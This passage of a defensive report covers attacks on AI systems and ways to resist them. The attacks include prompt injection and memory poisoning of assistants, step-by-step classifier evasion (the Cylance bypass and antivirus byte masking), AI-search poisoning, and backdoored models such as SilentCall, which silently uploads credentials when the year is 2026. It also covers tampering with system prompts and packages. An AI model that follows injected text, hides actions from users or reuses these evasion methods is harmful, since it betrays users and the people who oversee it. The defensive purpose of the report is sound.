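The 50 prompts came from 31 companies promoting themselves, not from criminals or researchers. Some prompts were meant to store entire paragraphs of advertising, and one came from a security vendor. Sellers of the ready-made tools, which include CiteMET, pitch them as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

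The counts come from links in email traffic, so they miss buttons that nobody emailed, and they don't measure how many readers clicked. Microsoft says that some of the behaviour reported in its own Copilot no longer works. Still, this is the clearest evidence of people using prompt injection for business purposes outside a laboratory.

The danger goes beyond advertising. Microsoft says an assistant that has learned to trust a website may also trust comments strangers leave there. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* describes CoSnitch, a chain of flaws from August 2026. Researchers at the security company Varonis combined malicious links with planted memories to make Copilot leak data. Microsoft has patched the flaws.

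If the invented shop's assistant has a memory, two limits would remove most of this risk. First, a link could fill in the message box but not send the message, so the customer would see the text first. Second, the memory would store only fixed items that code can check, such as a shoe size or a preferred language. The second limit would make the assistant less convenient, because it would no longer remember whatever customers told it.

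### What injections on the open web look like

Most of these cases show what is possible. To find out what people are doing in practice, Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly snapshots that each cover two to three billion web pages (*AI threats in the wild*, 2026). A program looked for well-known injection phrases, Google's Gemini model judged whether each one was out of place on its page, and people checked the results. The filtering was necessary because most matches were in articles about prompt injection.

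Much of what remained was fairly harmless. Some site owners had hidden jokes, such as an instruction to change the assistant's tone. Others asked assistants to include particular context in summaries, tried to get their businesses recommended over rivals, or told AI agents to stay away. One site sent agents to a page that never finished loading.

Google also found a few attempts to steal data, and several pages with commands to delete the files on a user's computer. These were crude, and Google thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work. It saw no significant use of the methods that researchers published in 2025. A study by the security company Forcepoint also found no sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. But according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains, which suggests that some people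 are using shared tools.

Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the starting number, so the rise could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200.

The low numbers are good evidence that mass attacks on web-browsing assistants were still rare and amateurish in early 2026, but weak evidence about targeted attacks. The archive leaves out most social media, and a search for familiar phrases will miss an injection that reads like ordinary correspondence, as EchoLeak's email did. More importantly, the archive covers only public web pages. An attacker who wants a shop's refunds would put the text in its contact forms, order notes or support inbox, which the archive doesn't include.

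### Separating reading from acting

David C recommends using ordinary code to limit what the system can do, rather than trying to keep bad text out. Filters for known attack phrases are especially weak because an attacker can keep rephrasing, though detectors are still useful once the product is running. Zenity's *AgentFlayer* reported that Microsoft's fix after an earlier demonstration against Copilot Studio seemed to be mainly a filter for known phrases. It stopped the published attack text, but Zenity warned that agents weren't necessarily safe.

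A better rule is to lower a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. David C credits this rule to an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. In the invented shop, anyone can post a review, but reviewers have no right to issue refunds, so the software should switch off the refund tool while the assistant is reading a review.

If a task requires both reading reviews and using tools, the shop can divide the work between two models. One reads the reviews and has no tools. It returns its findings in a form that code can check, such as a number from one to five or a choice from a fixed list of complaints. The other has the tools and never receives the reviews. The fixed form is essential because a free-form summary could carry the attacker's instructions to the second model. David C cites a 2025 paper by Debenedetti and colleagues, from Google and ETH Zurich,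 as one of the first major designs of this kind.

The computing cost is modest. If a fifth of the shop's conversations involve fetched text and the extra model costs five cents each time (both invented figures), the shop pays $5,000 a month. The bigger drawback is that the assistant can do less. It can report that 40 reviewers complained about sizing, but it can no longer read a supplier's email and carry out the reasonable requests in it, which for some products was the whole attraction.

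This separation doesn't help with direct injection, where the customer gives the instructions. It also doesn't stop planted text from misleading the person who reads the answer, as in the €0.02 bank transfer.

### Blocking the ways out

Willison (2025), commenting on Ravia's account of EchoLeak, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for a system that combines access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these prevents this kind of data theft. A support assistant usually needs the private data and can't avoid reading text from strangers, so operators tend to focus on restricting how it can send data out.

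That approach has a poor record when it consists of a list of approved addresses. EchoLeak used an approved address, ForcedLeak involved buying one, and SalesBleed leaked the data before the browser had loaded anything. The lists were sensible, but each covered only one route out for the data, or only one stage of that route. Tamilselvan points out that a browser rule can't control what a document scanner sends.

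The operator should therefore list every part of the product that can contact the outside world: displayed images and links, emails, generated files, link previews, and any place where code runs. The strongest block is a network rule that lets the assistant's machines connect only to named destinations. That rule doesn't cover the customer's or employee's browser, so the assistant shouldn't write web addresses at all. When a customer asks where a parcel is, the assistant can output the order number, and code can build the link to the courier's page. The shop then can't offer links its programmers didn't foresee, such as one to a manufacturer's repair guide. Someone also has to maintain the list of allowed destinations and, as ForcedLeak showed, check it for expired domains.

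Blocked exits protect secrets, but they do nothing about harmful actions inside the system. An injected refund never needs to leave the shop's network.

### Asking the user to confirm

The assistant can also ask the user to confirm an action before taking it. This works when the user is the victim. An employee who asked for a summary of an enquiry will probably refuse if the assistant asks to email 500 customer records to a stranger. Confirmation is useless against direct injection, because the attacker is the user and will approve the action.

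Salesforce called PipeLeak "configuration-specific" because customers could already have turned on human approval. Capsule replied that manual approvals defeat the purpose of an autonomous agent, and that the real fault was an insecure default. Both have a point, but few customers change a default. Salesforce later decided to require confirmation for emails, which suggests that it accepted part of Capsule's view.

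An action that seems safe enough to exempt from user approval can still leak data. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent for office work, could send email to the user's own inbox without approval. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) describes how injected instructions could make the agent send an email containing images from an outside site, which leaked data when the user opened it. The data could include links that let anyone holding them download the user's files.

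The confirmation should also come from code and show the actual recipient, amount and contents, because a steered model could write a reassuring description of a harmful action. Confirmations should be rare, because people who approve 30 harmless requests a day soon stop reading them. If the invented shop sent 10,000 refunds a month to its staff for approval, at the $5 it pays for a conversation with a person, it would spend $50,000, or five times what 50 attackers could steal at $200 each. Requiring staff approval only for refunds above, say, $100 would cost much less and halve what attackers could gain from each attempt.

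## Finding how inputs can fool classifiers and rankings

A classifier turns each input into a score and compares the score with a threshold. It doesn't follow instructions, so someone who wants it to let a virus through or accept an order on a stolen card has to use evasion, which means changing the input until its score crosses the threshold.

### The decision boundary

Write x for an input and f(x) for its score, and suppose the operator blocks everything that scores above 0. The inputs that score exactly 0 form the decision boundary. The attacker starts with an x that the classifier blocks and looks for a change δ such that

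f(x + δ) ≤ 0

while the altered input still does its job. What that means depends on the product. Research on images usually requires a change too small for a person to notice. Nobody looks at the bytes of a computer virus, so there the change can be enormous as long as the program still runs. Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, accordingly ask only that the change preserve what the malware does. A card thief can alter the amount and the delivery address, but the order still has to contain something worth stealing.

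Here is an invented scanner with simple arithmetic. It gives a file 3 points for each suspicious feature and takes off 0.5 for each string of text that is common in harmless programs. A file with four suspicious features scores 12, so the scanner blocks it. The attacker pastes in 25 harmless strings, the score falls to 12 − 12.5 = −0.5, and the file passes. The malicious part hasn't changed at all. (Strictly, 24 strings would do, since a score of exactly 0 isn't above 0.)

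An attacker who can see the model, known as a white-box attacker, can calculate the number from the two weights. A black-box attacker can only submit files and see the verdicts, but can still find the number in ten queries. Trying 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 strings shows that the answer lies between 16 and 32, and repeatedly halving that range leads to 24. Real classifiers have thousands of features, so the search takes longer. An attacker can also train an imitation of the classifier, attack that, and hope that the same inputs fool the original.

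Capping the credit for harmless strings at, say, 5 points keeps the malicious file's score at 7 or higher, however much text the attacker adds. But the cap also raises the score of a legitimate remote-support program with three suspicious features and 30 harmless strings from −6 to 4, so the scanner now blocks it.

### The Cylance bypass of 2019

Something very close to this happened to Cylance, a company owned by BlackBerry that sold an antivirus product based on a neural network. Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how the security company's researchers went about it:

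1. They turned on detailed logging, which recorded each file's score. The scale ran from −1000 for the most malicious files to +1000 for the most harmless.
2. They found the scoring code inside the product and wrote a small program that called it directly, so they could score any file as often as they liked.
3. They read the code and saw that the model used 7,000 features, many of which depended on strings in the file. Most properties of a program are hard to change, but anyone can add strings.
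4. They came across a list of exceptions for a few dozen families of programs, including one online game. They guessed that the game had caused false alarms, and that Cylance had then retrained the model in a way that favoured it.
5. They bought the game, extracted its text and stuck it on the end of Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool. The score went from −852 to +999.

The same method worked on the ten most common malware programs of May 2019. The researchers then tried 384 malicious files from online collections. When they added the strings several times, the product marked 88.54% of the files as harmless and caught the other 44.

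Skylight Cyber published its findings on 18 July 2019. Three days later BlackBerry (2019) replied that the bypass was not universal and only got around one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances. The 44 files support the company's claim that the bypass was not universal. There is less support for the implication that other components would stop the malware, because Skylight Cyber had run some of its altered hacking tools on machines with the product installed, and nothing stopped them. The CERT Coordination Center's public warning, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), adds that Cylance's internal tests put the success rate at 50%, which is still high for a technique that requires no rewriting of the malware.

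BlackBerry added tamper checks to the code that extracts features, adjusted the model to detect when a few features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The company told CERT that this fully fixed the flaw, but in September Skylight Cyber reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition. CERT expected the patch to stop these strings and make similar tricks harder to find, but thought the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering".

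The researchers had white-box access because the product ran on customers' computers, so anyone who could install it had a copy of the model. An operator that keeps a classifier on its own servers doesn't give users that access.

### What malware scanners withstand now

The Cylance trick would mostly fail against current products, but a different one works very well. *Breaking the Black Box* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 antivirus products, including Windows Defender, Kaspersky and McAfee, assuming an attacker who sees only each product's verdict.

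They first looked for the bytes that mattered. They overwrote the tail of a malicious file, submitted it, and kept narrowing the range until they reached a single byte that changed the verdict. Then they masked that byte and searched for the next. This took about 67 queries and two seconds per file, and in 93% of cases fewer than 20 bytes were decisive. With the results they trained an imitation of each product that could predict where the decisive bytes would be in a new file. Finally they compared three ways of altering malware from a test set of about 20,000 files:

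| Change to the file | Average share that evaded | Average size of the change, relative to the file |
|---|---|---|
| Add content from harmless programs | 9.43% | 345% |
| Rework the program's code, without locating the decisive bytes | 20.87% | 11% |
| Encrypt the predicted decisive bytes and restore them when the program runs | 83.78% | 3% |

Yang and colleagues point out that commercial products combine several methods and still detect mostly by looking for fixed patterns. Adding harmless text doesn't stop a fixed pattern from matching, so a product can resist added text even if its learned classifier is not robust to it. An attacker can still avoid a match by changing the bytes in the pattern.

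The experiment tested only how scanners handle files at rest. Antivirus products also watch what a program does once it starts, and this might well have caught some of the altered files. The researchers checked 48 files by hand, and 44 still worked after the encryption. The researchers could also make unlimited queries, which a scanner on a company's own server does not have to allow.

The attack also worked in reverse. Pasting a few decisive bytes into harmless programs caused false alarms in 9 of the 11 products, at an average rate of 81%. A software company could therefore lose customers if an attacker gets harmless files blocked.

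Attacks tend to succeed more often against research classifiers than against commercial products, so these results are a weaker guide to how a deployed product will do. Košťál and Jureček altered 18,750 malicious files that EMBER, a 2018 classifier, had caught, and 98.35% of them got past it. Most of ten leading commercial products held up against the same files, and nobody checked that the altered files still ran. One of the attack programs they used had earlier evaded EMBER 54% of the time but commercial products only 2% of the time. McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, report an average success rate of 78.8% against seven Android malware detectors, again with access only to verdicts. These figures are a good reason to test a classifier, but an operator can't use them to estimate how its own will do.

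### Fraud classifiers

The published evidence on fraud classifiers is thinner. *FraudBench* (2026), a proposed standard test, describes the research as fragmented across data sets, models, attacks and measures. It also warns against judging a fraud classifier by accuracy alone. If one order in 1,000 is fraudulent, a program that approves every order is 99.9% accurate but catches no fraud.

*FraudBench* argues for counting only attacks that a thief could carry out. A computer can easily find a change that gets a fraudulent transaction approved if it is free to alter the age of the account, but a thief can't do that. Many studies let the attack alter anything and discard the impossible results afterwards. A search restricted to possible transactions from the start may find attacks that this method misses.

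Keeping a model secret may protect it less than its operator hopes. *Foe for Fraud* (2025) describes a way to test this: attack a simple card-fraud model whose workings are visible, then submit the altered transactions to a different type of model trained on the same data. If the second model also approves them, a thief can develop the attack on a model they built themselves. Both models are research models, so even a high success rate would not show how a bank's live system would perform.

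A thief who probes a live fraud classifier faces a difficulty that malware writers don't. In the invented shop, every query is an order, which uses up a stolen card and leaves a record. The shop can make probing harder by limiting declined orders per device and delivery address, and by giving the same message for every refusal. But honest customers then won't learn why the shop turned them down, and some will give up.

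### Face and identity checks

When a bank signs up a customer online, it typically asks for a photo of an identity document and a selfie or short video. One classifier compares the two faces, and another is meant to check that a live person is in front of the camera.

Attackers can bypass the camera by using a virtual camera, which is software that a phone or computer treats as a real camera but that sends whatever video the attacker has prepared. CyberSec24's *Deepfake ID Checks Surge as Driver's Licenses Are Targeted* (2026) describes criminals doing this, sometimes with other software that imitates the phone as well. Some replay genuine videos stolen from the person they are impersonating. The face comparison then correctly finds a match, because the face is the customer's.

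CyberSec24 also cites Entrust, a company that sells identity checks, which reported that detections of deepfakes (synthetic images or video of a person) rose by 165% in a year. That rise could reflect more attempts, better detectors, or both, and the figure excludes attempts that succeeded.

Asking the applicant to turn their head or read out a number stops a recording, but not software that swaps the attacker's face as they move. SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026) reports the arrest in Spain of a man who allegedly made 38 attempts to impersonate 30 people in live video checks. He wanted digital certificates, which let the holder sign documents with legal force. According to the police, he used altered photographs, and a lighting rig to imitate the security features on forged documents. The scheme failed when the software briefly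 stopped working and the camera captured his own face.

At a court hearing covered in DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026), prosecutors accused a man of opening the accounts at the Dutch bank ABN AMRO with doctored images of his own face. Some of the identity documents came from social media, and others came from people who were asked for a copy of their ID when they answered an advertisement for a flat in Amsterdam. The bank began investigating after one application combined a woman's document with a selfie of a man. The defendant denied knowing about the deepfakes. *2,5 jaar cel voor deepfake-oplichter, maakte bijna 50 bankrekeningen aan* (van Dijke, 2026) reports a sentence of two and a half years in what appears to be the same case.

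Luck played a large part in both discoveries. A bank could look for such schemes by comparing each new selfie with those of earlier applicants, because images made from one man's face, like those behind the 46 accounts, may still resemble each other after doctoring. But the bank would have to store every applicant's face data, which privacy law restricts in many countries, and the comparison could wrongly flag siblings. The bank could also accept video only from its own app on phones whose software it can verify is unmodified. That makes virtual cameras much harder to use, but it shuts out customers who have only a laptop or an old phone. Low transfer limits in an account's first weeks are less of a burden, and they reduce losses even when the face check fails to catch a fraudster.

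### Rankings and AI answers

To manipulate a ranking, an attacker only needs to outscore the competing items, since there is no fixed threshold to pass. In an online shop or a search engine, much of the score comes from text written by people with a stake in the ranking.

AI search retrieves pages that seem relevant, then adds a step in which a language model writes an answer from them. If the pages agree on a false claim, the answer will probably contain it. An attacker can therefore poison the material a model retrieves by planting pages that state something untrue. These pages need no hidden instructions, so a filter for prompt injection won't catch them.

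Fraudsters manipulate AI search answers to pass off their own phone numbers as those of airlines and banks. Couch-Friedman (2026), in *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results*, explains that they break into the websites of universities, charities, museums and government bodies and publish PDF files full of fake customer-service numbers there, without the owners noticing. Google's AI Overview and AI Mode, which answer questions above or in place of the usual links, have then presented those numbers as official. In December 2025, the security company Aurascape described such a campaign against airline customers, which it believed was the first to target AI answers systematically.

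Frank on Fraud's *AI Search Poisoning* describes how a property developer named Rivlin asked Google's AI for a phone number to arrange a shuttle to his cruise ship. The person who answered knew the pickup point and quoted accurate prices. Rivlin gave his card details and found fraudulent charges the next morning.

Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reports that three Israeli researchers built a system that detected active campaigns against 374 brands, including Delta, Lufthansa, Airbnb and Chase, with thousands of new posts a day. The posts contain fake phone numbers written with emojis and unusual characters, which get past filters but which AI systems still read as numbers. Deleting a post may not help, because archived copies remain. The share of AI answers that contain a fake number could be high or tiny, since 374 is only the number of brands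 targeted.

OpenAI closed the researchers' report as "not reproducible" because a model's answers vary between queries. That variation only means the test needs repeating. If 2% of answers about a company's support line contain a fake number, someone who asks 20 times has a 33% chance of seeing it at least once, and someone who asks 150 times has a 95% chance. An operator can run that check on its own brand every week for very little money.

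Sellers can also use product text to manipulate a shopping assistant, much as the 31 companies tried to do with planted memories. To measure the effect on its recommendations, the invented shop could make two copies of its catalogue that differ only in one product's description. It would put the same few hundred shopping questions to the assistant with each copy, shuffle the order of the products every time, and compare how often the assistant recommends that product. If persuasive wording alone changes how often the product is recommended, the shop can rank products on facts that sellers don't write, such as return rates. New products have no return rates yet, so they would need another way to get seen.

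Bad recommendations that cut the invented shop's $40 million annual margin by 1% would cost it $400,000 a year. Fifty successful $200 refund frauds a month would cost it another $120,000 a year.

### Who pays first

When malware gets past a scanner, it infects the customer's computer, and the company that sold the scanner has to write a patch. When someone buys goods with a stolen card, the cardholder is usually the first to notice, often weeks later when the statement arrives. The cardholder's bank then commonly takes the money back from the shop, which has already sent the goods.

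In the ABN AMRO case, prosecutors asked the court to make the man pay the bank €6,240, or about €136 for each account. That sum doesn't cover any harm to the people whose documents he used, who had been looking for a flat and didn't know about the bank accounts in their names.

Fake support numbers leave the real company out of the transaction. Couch-Friedman tells the story of Marcia Hannon, who was travelling with a group of six people in their 70s and 80s and needed to change a flight with Swiss International Air Lines. She called a number that Google displayed, and the man who answered emailed her a card authorisation with the airline's logo. As soon as she signed it, an unrelated online marketplace charged her card $4,500. American Express flagged and blocked the charge, but other victims lose their money. Couch-Friedman writes that banks sometimes absorb a loss because an investigation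 would cost more, but that this is becoming less common.

None of this appears in the airline's accounts. Most of the affected companies the Israeli researchers contacted replied that the problem wasn't their responsibility, since nobody had breached their systems. Google excluded misleading AI answers from its rewards for reporting security flaws. So the customer bears the risk, and the operator may learn of the problem only when an angry customer calls.

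Hannon had tried the airline first. The phone number on her tickets was dead, and the chat window showed 47 people ahead of her for more than an hour. Although an operator can't rid the web of scams, it can staff its own phone line. In the invented shop, letting another 1,000 customers a month talk to a person instead of the assistant would cost $4,500, the same amount the fraudster tried to take from Hannon in one call.

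## Checking data, models, instructions and suppliers

Prompt injection and evasion target an unaltered component. An attacker who can alter the training data, model, system prompt or code that goes into the component can make it faulty before the first customer uses it, without sending it a crafted message. Staff tools and supplier accounts can change any of these, so they need checking too.

### Training data

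Microsoft released its Tay chatbot on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it within a day because it was posting racist and pro-Nazi messages. The company blamed a coordinated attack by some users. Tay is the usual example of poisoning, since Microsoft had said it would learn from its conversations. It is an imperfect example because many of the worst posts came from a feature that made Tay repeat whatever a user told it to, which involves no learning. Microsoft published little about what Tay had learned. The episode is better evidence of how quickly people will try to manipulate a public chatbot.

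Today's language models learn in two stages. In pretraining, they learn from an enormous collection of text, mostly from the public web. In post-training, developers use smaller, more carefully chosen datasets to teach them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Pretraining is easier for an outsider to tamper with because anyone can publish web pages. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%, which for a large model means an impractical number of pages.

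Souly, Rando and colleagues tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and generally gave the larger models more text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through that text. Each document began with a short piece of ordinary writing, followed by a trigger phrase and then random gibberish. If the backdoor worked, the model would write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

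Poisoning with 100 documents failed, but 250 were enough at every model size tested, even though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the text.

However, the backdoor only made the model produce gibberish, which is of little use to an attacker. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it without post-training, and they didn't test whether the backdoor would survive post-training. In a smaller experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

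A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to make an agent download and run an attacker's program. They poisoned only the pretraining text, then turned the models into agents with clean data. The backdoor survived in the largest model, which had 4 billion parameters. When a request mentioned a certain kind of folder name, the agent issued the attacker's command on 92.7% of the test requests. The researchers ran each request 32 times and counted it if the command appeared at least once, so a single run would succeed less often. The rate was 13.1% for the smallest model and 51.9% for the middle one. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

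Those results took far more than 250 poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the text, or about half a million documents. When they tried 2,500 documents, with a rare string of characters as the trigger, the command appeared on 1.4% of requests in a single training run. So a few hundred documents can cause a nuisance, but a reliable attack on an agent needed far more in this experiment. That offers little reassurance, because success rose with model size and commercial models are many times larger.

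An operator can rarely inspect the text that a supplier's model learned from. It can inspect the examples it adds itself. Suppose the invented shop retrains its assistant each month on its 500,000 conversations, and someone plants 1,000 of them. That is 0.2% of the data. A reviewer who reads 1,000 conversations at random has about a 14% chance of seeing none of the planted ones, and may not recognise the others. Adding more clean data may not help either: Souly and colleagues found that the count also mattered most in this kind of later training, with anything from 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples. (The shop's attacker does have a handicap. In the experiments the attacker wrote the model's replies as well, whereas a customer writes only one side of the conversation.)

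The useful check is to record where each training example came from and limit how many can come from one account. With a limit of five, an attacker needs 200 accounts to plant 1,000 conversations. The record doesn't show which examples are bad, but once someone identifies a bad account, the shop can remove its examples and retrain the assistant. The limit also means the assistant learns less from customers who contact support often, who may have the most difficult problems.

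### Models with a hidden trigger

Anyone can take an open-weight model (one whose files are free to download), train it a little further and publish the result. An operator choosing between such models mostly has benchmark scores to go by. In *SilentCall* (2026), Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues built backdoored agents to test whether these scores would reveal the backdoors.

Researchers generated about 9,000 conversations in which an assistant does software tasks, and made a clean and a poisoned version of each. The poisoned version gave the year as 2026 and added a command that uploaded the user's credentials to the attacker. Models trained on both versions behaved properly unless the system prompt gave the year as 2026. When it did, they issued the upload command on at least 99.6% of requests, usually did the requested job too, and didn't mention the upload in their replies. On 18 benchmarks,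 the larger backdoored models scored about the same on average as the model they were made from.

An operator could catch this particular backdoor by running its tests with several dates in the system prompt. This takes almost no effort and is worth doing. But the trigger could just as well be a product code or a customer's surname, and no operator can test every possible trigger.

Microsoft has built a scanner that doesn't need to know the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, rely on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. The scan goes like this:

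1. Give the model only the marker that normally precedes a user's message, and let it write. Repeat this with 510 different settings. Some of the output will be memorised training text.
2. Pick out the fragments that keep recurring.
3. Put each fragment in front of ordinary requests. A real trigger makes the model largely disregard the request, makes its output more predictable, and moves that output away from its normal answers.
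4. Rank the fragments by how strongly they have these effects, so that a person can try the likeliest ones.

The fragment needn't be exact, because part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced one fixed output, missing about one in eight. It wrongly flagged none of 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flags a fifth of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 13. For backdoors that make a model write insecure code, where the output varies, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models.

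False positive rates deserve particular suspicion. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) tests a different detector, which examines how further training has changed a model's weights (its parameters). The detector's published false positive rate came from models trained in one way. When the researchers tried six clean models trained with smaller adjustments at each step, the detector wrongly flagged two. After they corrected the calculation, it flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in that run. Another unusual but legitimate way of training could easily expose another such error.

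The chance that a flagged model really has a backdoor depends on how common backdoors are, which nobody knows. Suppose, for illustration, that one downloadable model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that a scanner catches 88% of those but wrongly flags 2% of clean models. Then only about 4% of flagged models have a backdoor. A website that hosts models would make many wrongful accusations, but a false alarm matters little to a shop choosing among dozens of models, since it can pick another.

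Pallakonda and colleagues describe a probe that needs fewer resources. The tester increases the randomness of the model's output and checks whether the hidden behaviour appears. At one such setting, a smaller backdoored model issued the upload command on about 1.3% of requests that had no trigger. If each request is independent, 300 requests give a 98% chance of seeing it at least once. A person or program still has to recognise the command as malicious. An attacker can also make the command appear less often without the trigger, and extra training in one variant roughly halved the rate.

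None of these methods can certify a model as clean, and all of them need the model's files. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that its scanner doesn't work on models that customers can reach only through a supplier's interface. Many commercial assistants run on such models. Their operators have to ask the supplier what it scanned for, and limit and monitor what the assistant does. In Pallakonda and colleagues' test, a monitor that reads each action before it runs caught every upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of harmless actions. But every upload used the same command, so the test doesn't measure how well the monitor would catch uploads that use other commands.

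### The system prompt

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI said someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, bypassing the company's review process. The change directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. xAI didn't name the person. Anyone who addressed Grok on X that day could have received one of these answers, even though no attacker took part in the conversation.

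xAI promised three controls. It would publish Grok's prompts, add checks so that employees couldn't change a prompt without review, and have staff watch Grok's answers around the clock.

Publishing the prompt lets outsiders object to it, but doesn't prove that the published text is the one in use. A digital signature can provide that proof. The reviewer's software computes a fingerprint of the approved text, a short number that changes if even one character does, and signs it with a secret key. The program that runs the assistant then loads only prompts with a valid signature. For this to work, the people who can edit the prompt must not be able to sign it alone.

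A signed and reviewed prompt can still lead to harmful answers. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler, and xAI attributed this to one of its own updates, which had been live for 16 hours. It is also hard to predict how a change will affect a language model just by reading it. Asking the assistant the same few hundred customer questions before and after each change and comparing the answers helps, although this will miss problems that the questions don't cover.

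In eight hours with a corrupted prompt, the invented shop's assistant would handle about 5,600 conversations. If it issued a $200 refund in every one, the shop would lose about $1.1 million. The daily limit on refunds would stop this early if it is enforced in code, not in the prompt.

### Code and packages

Suppliers update their software often, and an attacker can hide something harmful in an update. Two attacks on AI coding assistants illustrate this risk. These assistants are sold to programmers, but a shop gets its chat software in much the same way.

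In July 2025 an attacker used an access token (in effect, a password for programs) with excessive permissions to add a prompt to the public source code of Amazon's Q Developer extension, instructing the assistant to delete the user's files and Amazon cloud resources. Amazon published the prompt in an official release on 17 July and replaced that release about a week later. Programmers had installed the extension more than 950,000 times, though that total doesn't show how many received the bad version. Amazon said that an error in the attacker's code had kept the prompt from running and that no customer resources were affected. The attacker told a reporter that the aim was to expose poor security.

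The attack on Cline, another coding assistant, reached fewer machines, but its code ran. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that on 17 February someone used a stolen token to publish a version of its command-line tool on npm, a public library of software packages. The only change was an added script that installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Cline's extensions for code editors were unaffected. Likhith (2026), writing for the security company StepSecurity, reported about 4,000 downloads, some of which may have been made by automated systems.

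The release put OpenClaw, a powerful agent, on 4,000 machines whose owners hadn't asked for it, and accounts differ on how much harm this did. Cline stressed that OpenClaw is a legitimate project and that the release contained no malicious code. BeyondMachines, a security news site, pointed out that OpenClaw runs permanently in the background with broad permissions, so an unwanted installation effectively gives attackers a way into the machine. Endor Labs judged the overall impact to be low in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*. Nobody seems to have shown that the attacker used those installations.

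The attack may have started with one of Cline's own AI components. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* (2026) links the attack to a prompt injection flaw that the researcher Adnan Khan found in the workflow for sorting incoming problem reports. Strangers write those reports, so, as with the shop's reviews, the component that reads them shouldn't have access to anything valuable, such as the credentials for publishing software.

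Operators can make several checks on a new release, and the two attacks would have fared differently against them:

| Check | Amazon Q Developer | Cline |
|---|---|---|
| Did it come from the publisher's account? | Yes, Amazon released it | Yes, the thief had a valid token |
| Does it have a record linking it to the publisher's normal build process? | Probably, since the text was in the official source | No, the record was missing |
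| Did a second person approve the change? | Only if no token could skip the review | No, the thief skipped the whole process |
| Would waiting a day before installing have helped? | No, it stayed up for about a week | Yes, it stayed up for about eight hours |

Provenance is a signed record of which source code and build system produced a file, so that others can check it. Cline's normal releases had one, and monitoring services spotted the problem with this release because it did not. StepSecurity's monitor flagged the release 14 minutes after publication, but Cline took nearly eight hours to withdraw it. An installer that refuses packages without provenance would have protected its users during that time, though it would also block many legitimate packages whose developers don't publish provenance.

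The same techniques work for model files, with the same limits. A signature shows that the file is the one the publisher released, but it is still valid if the publisher planted a backdoor, as in *SilentCall*.

Waiting to install updates can leave a product open to attack, because some updates repair flaws that attackers are already using. A reasonable compromise is to delay routine updates by several days and have a person approve urgent ones.

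### Staff tools and the Binance theft

The largest theft to involve a company's own AI tool happened at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026. The tool was internal, and the attackers didn't go through any customer-facing component. The theft is relevant here because staff tools can often reach the same systems as customer-facing assistants, with fewer restrictions.

Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, gives the sequence from Binance's own report:

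1. In June an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets clicked on a search advertisement and installed a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had already learned what the engineer and his colleagues did.
2. In September a fake recruiter approached another engineer. The last stage of the interview was a coding exercise, which installed malware on the engineer's work computer.
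3. On 20 October the attackers used that computer to get into the internal AI tool, and with it compromised the computers of the first engineer and a third one.
4. On the first engineer's computer they found a token that allowed them to put new programs on Binance's servers.
5. On 29 October they used it to run a script that made Binance's wallets send out funds. Five wallets lost 233 million units of the currency XRP in four minutes, and other currencies followed.

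Binance put the total at about $6.3 billion. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it.

Ori Segal, who runs a security company, told The Jerusalem Post (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*) that every step was conventional apart from the internal tool. "None of it required a model," he said. He seems to be right, since four of the five steps above involve no AI, and it isn't clear from the published accounts what the tool did in the fifth. The attackers may have used prompt injection, or they may have used an engineer's ordinary access to a tool that could run commands on other people's computers. In the second case, making the model resistant to every prompt injection would have made no difference.

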